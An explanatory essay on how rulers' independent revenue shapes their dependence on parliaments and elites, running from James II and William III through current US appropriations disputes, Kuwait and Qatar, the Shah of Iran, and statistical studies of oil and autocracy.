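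The crown had influenced the election of the members who voted these grants. Charles had forced many towns to accept new charters, which changed who could choose their representatives. Towns with new charters elected 104 members in the mid-1680s, and only one belonged to the Whigs, the party that had tried to keep the Catholic James from the throne.

Even these members objected in November 1685 when James kept Catholic officers in an enlarged army. He sent them home and never called them again. He could do without them because none of his grants would lapse before 1690. This came closer to success than any other English attempt to escape Parliament, and it depended on money that Parliament itself had voted. James had enough for peacetime government and a standing army, but he probably could not have paid for a major war. His successor, William III, took in about £2.9 million a year, not counting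 loans, while fighting France, and still had to borrow.

James lost the throne before anyone could find out. He replaced Anglican landowners, his main supporters, with Catholics and Protestant dissenters in local office, which united both political parties against him. In 1688 several leading politicians invited William of Orange to intervene. William led the Dutch Republic's armies and was married to James's daughter Mary. He landed with an army, many of James's officers joined him, and James fled to France.

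Boix and Svolik's model of the ruling coalition fits this case better than the bargaining example, which doesn't apply because James needed nobody's money. He had paid for a larger army, but its officers had other loyalties, and he had alienated the people whose defection could remove him from power.

### Keeping William III short of time

Parliament made William and Mary joint monarchs in 1689 and passed the Bill of Rights, which repeated that the crown could not tax without Parliament's consent. Tomkins (2026), in *Money and the Making of the British Constitution*, notes that seventeenth-century Parliaments had already demanded this several times. Cox points to a newer clause, which made it illegal to collect a tax for longer than Parliament had granted it. Parliament then gave William the customs for six months, then another six months, one year, four years and finally five years. The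 customs made up over a fifth of his income, and he risked losing them at each deadline.

Cox measured how much this strengthened Parliament's bargaining position. He took the revenue that would lapse without a new vote, discounted it by 10 percent for each year before it lapsed, and divided it by the king's total income. If a king receives 100 a year and 75 of it lapses after one year, the threat of losing it equals 68 percent of his income. If the same 75 lapses after eight years, the figure is 35 percent, so a long grant can leave a king nearly as secure as a permanent one.

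| | James II | William III |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income, without loans | £1.9 million | £2.9 million |
| Value of the revenue Parliament could end, as % of income | 7 | 69 |
| Loans Parliament authorised per year, as % of income | 5.3 | 74.8 (1688–90) |

The figure for William is an estimate, because Parliament at first granted him almost no permanent income. Cox credits him with the permanent income he eventually received, which makes the result lower than it might have been.

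Parliament also voted more of its money for named purposes and audited the accounts more often. These controls would have helped little if the king could spend as he liked without consequences until the next reign. The conditions on Castile's *millones* had proved hard to enforce, but William faced a new vote on most of his income within a year or two.

A king might still have borrowed, gone to war and asked for consent afterwards, as Philip II did. Cox sees the same danger in a king who can borrow alone, because he can make Parliament choose between raising taxes and letting him default. In 1682 the Commons resolved to treat anyone who lent to the crown without its authority as an enemy of Parliament. William resisted parliamentary control of the national debt until 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and one of the customs grants was about to expire.

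Parliament's threat to cut off the king's money was weaker in the middle of a war, because carrying it out could lose the war. Parliament therefore came to use the threat against ministers. If members disliked a policy, they could refuse money until the king dismissed whoever had advised it, so they didn't have to choose between giving way to the king and deposing him.

In 1698 Parliament established the Civil List, which gave William a regular income for life to pay for his household, judges and officials. Parliament kept the army and navy dependent on frequent votes. Cox estimates William's permanent income at about £692,000, less than a quarter of what he had been receiving during the war. This was enough for him to live on in peacetime, but not to fight a war. The Bill of Rights also forbade him to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

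Members of Parliament even preferred to raise the land tax, which many of them paid, rather than customs and excise. Tomkins reads this as a sign that they still worried about who controlled taxation. They had seen that customs revenue could grow with trade and give a king more than they had intended.

In *From Revenue to Civil List, 1689–1702*, Reitan (2009) argues that the revolution made Parliament supreme in theory, but that crown and Parliament shared power in practice. William still chose his ministers and commanded his army, and he accepted the short grants because they came with far more money. Tax receipts were more than double the Restoration average by 1695 and triple it by 1700. This money let William fight Louis XIV for nine years, whereas a king who relied on independent revenue was limited to what it brought in.

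### Was 1689 the turning point?

North and Weingast think that a king who can change the rules whenever he likes cannot make a believable promise. The Stuarts broke their agreements with lenders and so could borrow little, and only by force. After 1689 the king needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan, and many members of Parliament were the kind of people who lent money. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697. Two kings had also been removed in forty years, which gave their successors a reason to keep the deal.

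Economic historians have disputed several parts of this account. English interest rates did not match the lowest on the Continent until about 1730, which seems late if lenders trusted the new arrangements at once. Cox replies that lenders mostly deal with an unreliable king by lending him less, and shows that England's long-term debt grew from nothing before 1693 to £29.6 million in 1715. War explains some of this growth, but it does not fully explain Parliament's new control over borrowing, because loans authorised by Parliament still equalled 46 percent of royal income in 1699–1700, after the war had ended.

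Cox also disagrees with North and Weingast about what the revolution fixed. He argues that Parliament had more reason to fear for its constitutional rights than the Stuarts' subjects had to fear for their property. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, also gives less weight to property. He studied 750 members of the Restoration Parliament and argues that the settlement's main achievement was a stable coalition of elites who no longer fought over questions such as religious conformity. This helps explain why James II fell despite his revenue, since religion had divided him from people who had no dispute with him over taxes.

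Henriques and Palma date the change earlier, to the Civil War. By their count, English Parliaments granted every tax that kings requested before 1600 and refused 7.7 percent of requests after that. The share of bills that became law fell to 12 percent in 1625–49, rose to 33 percent in 1650–74 and was only 36 percent in the last quarter of the century, which includes the Glorious Revolution. Growth in income per head also began around 1650. They see 1689 as advancing a process that was already well under way.

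Their figures do show a break in the middle of the century, but the share of successful bills also rose to 62 percent in 1700–24, which suggests a second one. The history of royal revenue also suggests two steps. The Civil War and the settlement of 1660 ended the king's power to raise money on his own authority. Parliament then undid part of its victory by granting Charles II and James II revenue for life, and both used it to rule without calling Parliament. If the rules had stopped changing in 1660, a luckier or more tactful James might have become an absolute ruler like the Danish kings. England avoided this partly because James turned his supporters against him and partly because a Dutch army came to help them.

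### The rule in the United States

The US Constitution, drafted in 1787, contains the same rule. Its Appropriations Clause allows officials to take money out of the Treasury only if Congress has passed a law providing for it. A president could get round this by keeping money out of the Treasury, but the Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires officials to deposit government receipts there, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains in an analysis of a dispute over Venezuelan oil. The Antideficiency Act generally bars officials from spending more than Congress has provided.

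Congress can loosen these limits by voting money in advance. A law of 1935 sets aside the equivalent of 30 percent of each year's customs receipts for farm support and other agriculture programmes. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the administration used this money to move $300 million into a food programme for mothers and young children, according to The Conference Board's *WIC Program Receives $300 Million in Funding from Tariff Revenues*. News From The States reported that the transfer needed no approval from Congress. Like James II's customs, this money grows with the duties the government collects, whether or not Congress is sitting. Courts still review the duties themselves. In 2026 the Supreme Court held some of the president's tariffs unlawful, and importers are due refunds of $166 billion, according to Law360's *Dems Seek GAO Review Of $166B Tariff Refund Operation*.

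The Venezuelan dispute concerns money from abroad. In January 2026 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would sell Venezuelan oil and that the proceeds "will be controlled by me, as President". The first sale brought in $500 million, which went into a bank account in Qatar that Venezuela owned and the United States controlled. About $300 million of it went to pay Venezuelan public employees. Later proceeds went to accounts managed by the US Treasury, and the energy secretary expected up to $1.5 billion a month.

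The administration says the money is not American. Trump's executive order describes it as the property of the Venezuelan government, held by the Treasury only as a custodian, although the order leaves the secretary of state to decide on payments. If that is right, the proceeds are not federal receipts and Congress need not appropriate them. The Cato Institute questions this and asks what authority allows the executive to pay the money out. In April, four Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine the arrangement, including whether it complies with the Antideficiency Act. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Castro (2026), they complain that officials have sweeping discretion over the money and no defined oversight. At $18 billion a year, the proceeds would be far too small to run the American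 government, but a president could use them to fund a good deal of foreign policy.

A second dispute concerns gifts. In October 2025 the administration began demolishing the East Wing of the White House to build a ballroom, which Trump said private donors would pay for. The donors include Amazon, Palantir and Lockheed Martin, and the estimated cost has reached $400 million. The National Trust for Historic Preservation sued, arguing that the project needed Congress's approval. The administration replied that the president has broad authority over the White House grounds and that the building serves national security. Roll Call's *White House ballroom must be approved by Congress, court rules* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court ruled against the administration by two to one in August 2026. The majority wrote that the decision belonged to Congress and was "not a matter for Executive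 self-help".

Later that month the Supreme Court let construction continue, apparently by five votes to four, without deciding whether the project was lawful. According to Roll Call's *Supreme Court rules ballroom construction can continue* (2026), the majority thought the Trust probably had no right to sue, because the project had not injured it in the way the law requires. Chief Justice John Roberts and three other dissenting justices thought the ballroom was "likely unlawful" and infringed Congress's power of the purse.

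That obstacle is common in disputes over public money. Brookings' *GAO's role in appropriations oversight* notes that there is often no clearly injured party to bring a case, so Congress and the executive have historically settled most of these questions politically, with GAO advising Congress. GAO tends to take Congress's side. In September 2026, it found that the president could not withhold approved spending of more than $800 million until the authority to spend it expired (Freking, 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*). But a year earlier, the Supreme Court had declined to block a similar move involving $4.9 billion of foreign aid, citing the president's authority over foreign affairs.

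*The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), a law review article, argues that Congress should enforce its spending laws mainly by political means and work to reclaim its power. Congress can refuse money or attach conditions to it, as English Parliaments did in the 1690s. Democrats are trying to write tighter conditions into the next spending bills. Republicans introduced a bill to authorise the ballroom but had not moved it forward by August, and construction went ahead without authorisation.

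## What happened to merchants and ruling families when Gulf rulers received oil money?

European rulers with an income of their own still lived partly on other people's money, even at the height of Castile's silver or Denmark's toll. In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, oil supplied more than 90 percent of government revenue (Beblawi 1987, *The Rentier State in the Arab World*). In the bargaining example, a ruler who already has 90 of the 100 units he wants concedes only 12.5 to get the rest.

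The Gulf monarchies come closest to testing how rulers behave when they hardly need their subjects' money. In Kuwait and Qatar, leading merchants grew richer but lost most of their say in government, while the ruler's relatives took over the ministries. Yet Kuwait also had an elected parliament for most of the years between 1963 and 2024, which the bargaining theory would not predict.

### Merchants before oil

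In the early twentieth century Kuwait and Qatar were small sheikhdoms that depended on Britain. Their people lived by pearl diving and, in Kuwait, by trade, so their rulers depended on merchants. The political scientist Jill Crystal compared the two countries before and after oil, drawing on British records and a year spent in the Gulf. *Kuwait on the eve of oil* (1990), a chapter of her book, describes Kuwait's merchants as a united elite. They had no vote, but they had access to the palace through marriage and through the *majlis*, a gathering where a host receives visitors and hears their requests.

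The larger trading houses made their money by importing British goods and reselling them around the northern Gulf. They invested some of the profits in date growing and ships, according to MERIP's *Class and State in Kuwait* (1985).

In Kuwait, the merchants' hold on the ruler had weakened before oil. The ruling Al-Sabah family had once relied on gifts from merchants, but Mubarak al-Sabah, who came to power in 1896, built a customs house and taxed trade instead. He also had income from pearling and from date plantations in Iraq. A British official of the time called his rule "personal and absolute" and noted that he excluded his relatives and mostly used slaves to run his departments. *The Origins of Kuwait’s National Assembly* (Herb 2016) argues from this that merchant power depended on a particular way of funding government, which ended decades before oil. Still, the merchants paid the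 customs duties, and Mubarak could not have collected them if trade had moved to another port.

### The council of 1938

In 1938 merchants demanded legislative councils in Kuwait, Dubai and Bahrain, the main trading ports among the Arab sheikhdoms. An early twentieth-century British gazetteer recorded 65 steamer visits to Manama in Bahrain, 50 to Dubai and 34 to Kuwait. It recorded none to Doha in Qatar or to Abu Dhabi, where no similar movement appeared.

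Kuwait's merchants had the support of the local British agent and of most of the ruling family, who were quarrelling with the ruler. The ruler gave way and a council began work. Oil production did not start until 1946, so the oil revenues were still small payments from a company with drilling rights. The council soon tried to take control of them, as did the council in Dubai. The British then stopped supporting Kuwait's council, and the ruler's relatives helped him close it in 1939. In return they received most of the posts in the new government departments, though few of them had worked in government before.

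The ruler had divided his opponents, much as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, but he did so mainly by giving out offices. The merchants had no offices to give, so they could not match his offers.

Crystal writes that oil arrived just when the influence of Kuwait's merchants was at its peak. Herb thinks they had already lost, and the dates support his view, because the merchants' council closed seven years before Kuwait produced any oil. But they had at least been strong enough to force the ruler to accept a council, and once he had a large income from abroad, they had much less to threaten him with.

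### Wealth in return for power

In 1970 the Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy set out the idea of the rentier state, taking Iran as his main case. He was interested in governments that regularly receive large rents from abroad and can therefore spend heavily without taxing heavily. Beblawi turned this into a definition with four parts:

- Rents make up most of the economy.
- They come from abroad. A rent that people inside the country pay needs a productive economy behind it, while a foreign rent can support a country that produces little else.
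- Only a few people produce them. In the Arab oil states, 2 to 3 percent of workers generated 60 to 80 percent of GDP.
- The government receives them directly.

Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on the subject with Beblawi, distinguished "productive" states, which rely on taxes from their own economies, from "allocative" states, which distribute money from abroad. Beblawi thought that citizens who pay virtually no tax make far fewer political demands. He wrote that an oil state's budget is a list of promised spending, with almost nothing about taxes.

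Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, who ruled Kuwait from 1950 to 1965, began to distribute some of the money. To give prominent families a stake in the state, the government bought land from them at prices that had little to do with market value. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates later copied the system. Laws throughout the Gulf also required foreign companies to sell through local agents, and most states required them to take a local partner. The Alghanim family of Kuwait, for instance, sold General Motors cars. A merchant with an agency collected a share of every sale without facing competition from the manufacturer.

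Crystal calls this "a trade of wealth for formal power" in *State formation and oil* (1990). No document records the terms of this tacit arrangement, but she finds that the merchants stopped pressing political claims. In Meng and colleagues' terms, the ruler stopped sharing power with the merchants and shared spoils instead. The merchants also became easier to control, because their new wealth depended on licences, contracts and land purchases that the government could withdraw.

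The merchants kept some role in politics. They held four of the five seats on the committee that drafted Kuwait's constitution in 1962. Nosova's doctoral thesis on the merchant elite shows that some families stayed active in parliamentary politics and did not always support the government. She finds that merchants still have strong means of influencing how the state distributes its money. She argues that business families differ too much for a single bargain to describe them all. Crystal's account is better suited to describing how the merchants lost their position as the ruler's main partners.

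### Why Qatar was different

Qatar had little trade besides pearls, and only a small group of merchants. It exported 2,000 barrels of oil a day in 1949 and 570,000 in 1973. Its settled population rose from 27,000 at the start of the twentieth century to more than 350,000 by the mid-1980s. Crystal argues in *Qatar* (1990) that oil led the governments of Kuwait and Qatar to adopt similar policies, but that the merchants' strength before oil affected what they got. The ruler dominated the merchants far more thoroughly in Qatar than in Kuwait.

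Laws of the 1960s protected Qatari merchants by allowing only Qataris to own land and requiring companies to be at least 51 percent Qatari. But the Library of Congress's Country Studies series reports that some laws of the 1970s limited prices and profits. Members of the ruling Al Thani family also traded, and sometimes used their connections to win contracts. Unlike Kuwaiti merchants, whose market the state protected for them, Qatari merchants might have to compete with sheikhs.

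The Al Thani were also a large and quarrelsome family, and with no strong merchant class to ally with, a Qatari ruler had to manage them largely alone. Opposition was usually intrigue within the family. In 1972 Khalifa bin Hamad Al Thani took the throne from his cousin, and in 1995 his own son took it from him. Neither change brought in a parliament with real power. This supports the earlier argument that independent revenue can make coups more attractive while weakening assemblies.

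### Relatives in the ministries

In Kuwait too, the relatives who helped close the council in 1939 became the ruler's main partners. According to Crystal's *Kuwait after oil* (1990), the ruling family had been a weak institution, and earlier rulers had preferred merchants and court favourites. In the 1950s the ruler dropped his merchant allies and relied instead on a stronger ruling family and wider support among citizens, many of whom took state jobs.

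Herb calls a system like this a dynastic monarchy, meaning that the ruling family governs as a group and its members hold the most important posts. He traces it to Kuwait in 1939 and argues that the other Gulf families followed Kuwait's example. An emir could now pay his ministers well, but he could not easily dismiss them, because they were his brothers and cousins and many had their own supporters. They could also replace him without ending the monarchy. Saudi princes did this to King Saud in 1964, although Saudi Arabia has since moved from family consensus towards one-man rule.

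Boix and Svolik's model helps explain why ruling families could restrain a ruler when merchants could not. The ruler no longer needed the merchants' money once he had oil revenue, but his relatives ran departments and could choose his successor, so they could still threaten him. They also had their own money. Beblawi cites a report that people accepted a Saudi prince's right to draw on the budget of any ministry he headed.

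But a family that restrains its ruler may not protect anyone else. Abdullah al-Salim was a liberal by most accounts, yet he achieved little for eleven years because his relatives opposed reform. In Bahrain in 2011, the crown prince seems to have favoured reform until others in the family, including the king, overruled him. Relatives who share the income have good reason to stop a ruler from sharing power more widely. Ahmad al-Khatib, a Kuwaiti opposition politician, wrote in his memoirs that after 1939 the Al-Sabah behaved like princes who had come to power "by the sword".

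### Why Kuwait had a parliament

Kuwait became independent on 19 June 1961, and within a week the Iraqi prime minister, Abd al-Karim Qasim, claimed it for Iraq. The Soviet Union blocked Kuwait's admission to the United Nations. Kuwait could not defend itself, and its enemies described it as a family that owned an oilfield and was kept in power by Britain. In July the emir sent a delegation to Arab capitals. When it met Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, the merchants spoke for the group and tried to convince him that Kuwaitis supported the ruling Al-Sabah family. The delegates reported afterwards that letting Kuwaitis take part in government would take away "a weapon that is often used against us".

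On 26 August the emir began preparing elections for a constitutional convention, and Kuwait had a constitution by the end of 1962. It allowed a majority of the elected members of the National Assembly to remove a minister. The emir's son, who sat on the drafting committee, tried to raise the requirement to two thirds, but the emir sided with the merchants. The Assembly has never voted to remove a minister, but several ministers have resigned because they expected to lose a vote. Bahrain's lower house needs a two-thirds majority to remove a minister, and the other Gulf monarchies allow no such vote.

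Herb concludes that the Iraqi threat was the main reason for Kuwait's constitution. If merchants had been the reason, Dubai and Bahrain should have strong parliaments too, since their ports were at least as busy. Kuwait's merchants differed somewhat from Dubai's, many of whom were of Persian origin, and from Muscat's, who were mostly Indian, but Herb doubts that this mattered enough to explain Kuwait's stronger parliament. Citizens of all the Gulf monarchies demanded a share in government at some point, and rulers usually ignored them.

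In the terms of the bargaining theory, the emir still needed his subjects' public support when foreigners doubted his right to rule, and oil money could not convincingly buy it. This kind of need can end more suddenly than a need for taxes. Qasim fell in 1963, Abdullah al-Salim died in 1965, and the interior ministry rigged the vote in at least one district in 1967. The ruling family closed the Assembly in 1976, reopened it in 1981 and closed it again in 1986, after the opposition had won a majority and begun to question ministers. In 1990 the family replaced it with a council that had few powers.

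The price of oil does not explain these changes. The 1976 closure followed a large increase in oil income, as the bargaining theory predicts, but the family reopened the Assembly when prices were near a peak and closed it again in 1986, the year they collapsed. Outside threats do not explain everything either, because the 1986 closure came during the Iran-Iraq War. The best evidence for Herb comes from the period after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Kuwaiti politicians, including opposition leaders, met the exiled ruling family in Saudi Arabia and offered their support if it promised to restore the 1962 constitution. The American government had also been talking about democracy in the Gulf to justify the war. The family kept its promise after liberation.

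### The suspension of 2024

For three decades the family left the Assembly in place. In 2016 Herb thought it had become harder to take away because Kuwaitis had grown attached to it. But it had often deadlocked with cabinets that it could block but not choose. On 10 May 2024 Emir Mishal al-Ahmad Al-Sabah suspended it and seven articles of the constitution for up to four years, as Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait* describes. He lost no income by closing it, whereas William III would have lost most of his by closing Parliament.

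The Assembly was still suspended in early December 2026, and the emir's government was making law by decree:

- In June 2026 the Kuwaiti newspaper Al-Jarida reported that a committee of the Constitutional Court had rejected a challenge to the law suspending the Assembly's internal rules.
- In August a decree-law barred naturalised Kuwaitis from voting or standing for election, according to Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026). The government would have little reason to settle who may vote if it never meant to hold an election, though the change would also make the electorate smaller.
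- In September the highest ordinary court overturned the acquittals of 15 people, most of them former members of the Assembly, and imprisoned a number of them for contesting the emir's authority. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kuwait Court Orders Imprisonment of Former MPs, Including Musallam Al-Barrak* (2026) names the best known, who used to win more votes than any other Kuwaiti politician. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights called the prosecutions a continued targeting of members of the dissolved Assembly.
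- In December the cabinet approved a higher threshold for the State Audit Bureau's oversight of spending, as Arab Times' *Kuwait Cabinet reviews security threats, business reforms and major policy changes* (2026) reported. The bureau would check contracts and other transactions in advance only from one million dinars upwards.

At the same meeting, the cabinet condemned continuing Iranian attacks, according to the newspaper Al-Anba. Kuwait again faces an outside threat, but this time the emir has not restored the Assembly. This is consistent with Herb's argument that a threat leads to liberalisation only in particular circumstances. He argued that a threat from Iran makes Bahrain's Sunni rulers less willing to share power with a Shia majority. In 1961 Iraq denied that Kuwait was a country, and the emir needed his subjects to contradict it. If Kuwait's allies will now defend it whether or not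 it has a parliament, the current emir has less reason to call one.

### The Shah's isolation

Mohammad Reza Shah of Iran lost his throne despite his oil money. His revenue grew enormously when oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74. Mousavi (1996), in a doctoral thesis on Iran's political economy, describes a state that was free of social pressures, controlled political groups and dominated economic decisions. The Shah had the independence that Philip II and Charles I had sought, yet mass protests and strikes drove him out of the country in January 1979.

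The sociologist Theda Skocpol had just published a theory of revolutions in which old regimes collapse under military pressure from abroad. Iran did not fit, because no foreign power had defeated the Shah's large army. In *Rentier state and Shi'a Islam in the Iranian Revolution* (Skocpol 1982), she argued that oil had isolated him. His government dealt with Iranians mainly by spending money on them and policing them, without an alliance with any social class, and his land reform had weakened the landowners who might have supported him. When the protests spread, no group had both the strength and the motive to defend him.

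The Shah's opponents had kept their own organisation and income. The merchants and craftsmen of the bazaars, Iran's traditional markets, paid religious dues that supported the Shia clergy independently of the state. Mosques and bazaar networks could spread a message, feed strikers and close the shops of a whole city. The Shah's government had fined and jailed shopkeepers in the mid-1970s, blaming them for inflation, whereas the same kind of merchant in the Gulf owed his fortune to a state agency or land sale.

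Late in 1978 oil workers went on strike and cut off most of Iran's exports. A ruler whose income comes from oil can ignore taxpayers, but he still needs the few people who produce the oil, and repression had not made Iran's oil workers loyal.

Skocpol's argument cannot be the whole explanation, since the Gulf rulers depended on oil at least as much and survived. One difference is that Iran had about 34 million people in the mid-1970s, so it had much less oil money per person than Kuwait. Herb's work suggests another. He argues that a monarchy without a governing family is more likely to split when the ruler ages or weakens. The Shah was secretly ill with cancer, and his army and ministries were not run by relatives who stood to lose everything with him.

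The political scientist Sean Yom, whose argument Herb summarises, traces the difference to how each regime began. Yom thinks the ruler of Kuwait was so weak in the 1930s, with merchants against him and British support wavering, that he had to build a broad coalition, which later protected the regime. Herb objects that the coalition of 1939 excluded the merchants. But when the Al-Sabah lost their country in 1990, they could turn to politicians with their own followers, several of whom owed their standing to an Assembly the family had closed. The Shah had left no independent politicians who could offer him similar support. His last prime minister, Shapour Bakhtiar, came from the opposition, and Bakhtiar's own party expelled him for taking the job.

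## Does oil income concentrate power in one ruler across countries?

After the oil boom, Kuwait's emirs were surrounded by powerful relatives, while the Shah of Iran had almost nobody who could restrain or defend him. Political scientists have compared many countries to find out which outcome is more typical. *Oil income and the personalization of autocratic politics* (Fails 2019) comes closest to answering the question. It found that after an autocratic regime's oil income rose, power within the regime became more concentrated in its leader, which political scientists call personalism.

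Most other statistical studies of oil test whether it keeps countries from becoming democratic or helps governments stay in office. They provide only indirect evidence about personalism, because a government can resist democracy and stay in office for decades without its leader gaining any power over his colleagues.

### Scoring a leader's power

Personalism is hard to measure because constitutions seldom reveal it. Stalin's Politburo, for example, kept nearly the same rules after he came to dominate it. Fails used a measure developed by the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, based on eight questions about what a leader does in practice. Four concern armed force: whether he controls the security services himself, promotes officers for their loyalty to him, raises armed units outside the regular army, and jails or kills officers without a fair trial. The others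 are whether he fills high offices as he pleases, has founded his own ruling party, chooses the members of its leading committee, and can count on that committee to approve his decisions. A statistical model combines each year's answers into one score.

The eight questions suit some regimes better than others. The Gulf monarchies have no ruling party, and none of the questions directly covers the ruler's family, which restrains him there. Answering the questions also takes judgement, since researchers must decide from histories and news reports whether a committee really debated a decision or only approved it.

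### Personal power after a rise in oil income

Autocracies dominated by one leader rely more on income from natural resources than other autocracies do, and Fails investigated why. He compared each regime with itself over time, so lasting differences between regimes, such as religion or colonial history, cannot explain his result. He also checked whether power became more concentrated in one leader after oil income rose, because concentrated power could itself increase reliance on oil. A leader who already rules alone might pump more oil and neglect other industries, whose owners could become his rivals.

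Personalism increased after oil income did, which supports the view that oil income helps leaders gain power. A leader with oil can pay his supporters directly and avoid building institutions, such as a party, that might later restrain him. Fails adds that this helps explain why oil seems to hold back democracy, because regimes dominated by one person are less likely to become democratic. The order of events is not conclusive, though, since a leader who planned to take more power could raise oil output first.

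Fails compared each regime with itself over time, so his estimate draws mostly on regimes whose oil income changed a lot. Chad, for example, began exporting oil in 2003. Two years later, a referendum removed the two-term limit that would have ended Idriss Déby's presidency in 2006, and he stayed in office until he died in 2021. But Uganda's parliament also abolished presidential term limits in 2005, when the country produced no oil. Individual cases can point either way, but Fails's estimate suggests that, on average, leaders gathered more power when they had more oil money.

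Oil should matter most to a ruler's power when rulers without it have no similar source of income. During the Cold War many of them had one, because the United States and the Soviet Union paid friendly governments and often did not mind how they ruled. Around 1990 much of this money stopped, and the remaining donors began to ask for elections and opposition parties. A ruler who needed their money had to share power, while one with oil could refuse or make smaller concessions.

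Benin and Gabon, two former French colonies in Africa, illustrate the difference. By 1989 Benin's president, Mathieu Kérékou, could no longer pay his civil servants. He called a national conference, which took away most of his powers in 1990, and he lost the presidential election the next year. Gabon exported oil, and its president, Omar Bongo, legalised opposition parties in 1990 but stayed in office until his death in 2009. Oil was not his only advantage, since French troops landed in Gabon during the riots of 1990.

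Studies that measure only oil income may understate the effect of independent revenue during the Cold War, because they count a subsidised ruler without oil as having no independent revenue.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose ten officers seize power in a country and govern it together without elections. Oil could then change three things:

- Democracy: the officers use the money to put off elections or to close the remaining newspapers.
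- Survival: the group stays in power for twenty years instead of eight.
- Personal power: one officer removes the other nine and governs alone. The country is no less democratic than it was, and to an outsider the same regime is still in charge.

Oil could cause any one of these without the others. It could even help the group survive because all ten share the income, and personal power might then fall as the group's chances of survival rose. The ruling families of the Gulf are close to this case.

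### How long regimes and parties last

*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2013) studied how autocracies ended in 114 countries between 1947 and 2007. In an average year, 2.2 percent of the autocracies became democracies, and another 2.4 percent lost power to a different autocratic group, as Libya's monarchy did to Muammar Gaddafi's officers in 1969.

They split each country's oil income into its average over the whole period and how far each year's income was from that average. Countries with more oil income on average became democratic less often. But when a country's own oil income rose above its average, its chance of becoming democratic hardly changed, while the chance that a rival autocratic group would take over fell. On their main estimate, doubling oil income cuts the risk of such a takeover by about a fifth, from 2.4 to 1.9 percent a year.

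The Middle East and North Africa contribute heavily to this result because oil income varied about four or five times as much within countries there as elsewhere. When Wright and colleagues allowed for a separate effect in that region, the estimate for the rest of the world was about 15 percent smaller and significant only at the 10 percent level. The protection also seemed strongest in a regime's first ten years. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's argument implies that windfalls mainly endanger rulers who are still choosing their supporters, which would make this pattern surprising, but the difference between young and old regimes was too uncertain to rely on.

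The result depends on what counts as the end of a regime. When Wright and colleagues instead used changes in Polity scores, a widely used rating of how democratic countries are, the link between a country's own oil income and these non-democratic changes was no longer statistically clear. The scores missed 57 takeovers on their list, including the one in Libya, because one autocracy replaced another. They also showed 79 breaks in countries where the same regime stayed in power, and in 59 of those cases the leader stayed too.

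Neither measure would record what Fails was looking for, because a regime does not end when a leader purges his colleagues or a prince deposes his father. Wright and colleagues list no regime collapse in Qatar, despite the palace coups of 1972 and 1995.

### Oil and coups

Oil gives a ruler more money to pay his allies, but it also gives his rivals more to fight over. *Oil and political survival* (Andersen and Aslaksen, 2013) reviews models that differ on which effect is stronger. In one, by Acemoglu and two colleagues, oil money pays for soldiers to repress the public but also tempts the soldiers to take power.

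The evidence on takeovers favours the view that oil protects the ruler. Wright and colleagues also found that autocracies spent more on their armies when oil income rose, and they suggest that this deterred coups. This evidence is indirect, because their data show which regimes fell but not how many officers plotted and failed or decided not to try. Higher military spending could mean that soldiers were content, or that they were strong enough to demand more. In the second case, the ruler would be buying his safety from people who could still remove him and would not be much freer than before.

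Andersen and Aslaksen studied how long governments lasted, using more than 600 spells in office in up to 152 countries. Their main sample covered 500 spells that began in 1975 or later. The average spell lasted almost five years, and an increase in oil production worth 14 percent of GDP was associated with about ten more months in office. The effect appeared only in countries that were not democratic when the government took office.

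They counted the years that a leader's party held power, and used the leader's own tenure only where he had no party. The count therefore continued when Raúl Castro took over from his brother Fidel in Cuba, because both were Communists, and when General Andrés Rodríguez overthrew the dictator Alfredo Stroessner in Paraguay in 1989, because both belonged to the Colorado Party. This is a serious drawback for studying personal power, since a party that replaces its leader is restraining him. Earlier studies of individual leaders' tenure also found that leaders with oil lasted longer. One, which covered 26 African countries, found no such effect for other minerals.

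Andersen and Aslaksen could not always separate the effect of oil in autocracies from the effect of having a monarch or personal ruler, because autocracies with such rulers also tended to have oil. Oil may help these rulers stay in power, or they may stay in power for other reasons.

Governments lasted longer in countries with oil, or with diamonds that only large companies could mine, and somewhat less long in countries with more income from other minerals. Andersen and Aslaksen suggest this is because extracting oil usually takes expensive equipment that only governments and large companies can afford, while a government's opponents can collect and sell some minerals themselves. A resource therefore seems to help a ruler when he controls the income, and can hurt him when his rivals do.

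In a 2004 study that Andersen and Aslaksen cite, Benjamin Smith found that regimes with oil lasted longer and faced fewer civil wars and anti-state protests. He concluded that repression did not explain this and suggested that researchers look at how oil-rich rulers had built strong coalitions. If he is right, oil may often keep regimes in power by holding a ruling coalition together rather than by making one ruler independent of it.

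### Does oil keep countries from becoming democratic?

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income, the share of Muslims in the population and other differences. Specialists on the Middle East had long blamed oil for the region's lack of democracy, but nearly all its governments were authoritarian, so they had few democracies there for comparison.

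Ross tested three explanations and found tentative support for each. The first is the rentier argument that light taxes and heavy spending reduce the demand for accountability. The second is that oil lets governments pay for larger security forces. The third is that growth based on oil may not bring the social changes, such as wider education and more specialised work, that help produce democracy elsewhere.

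The tax explanation comes from European history and may not apply elsewhere. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they spent the money. Heavy taxes there had led to revolts, especially in the countryside, but not to pressure for democracy. Boucoyannis made a similar point about England.

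In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the whole claim in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They collected data on 163 countries from 1800 to 2006 and, like Fails, compared each country with itself over time, because oil-rich countries might be undemocratic because of their history or culture rather than their oil. Once they accounted for these lasting differences, they found no sign that more oil meant less democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources and judged that 45 had either benefited politically or seen no effect.

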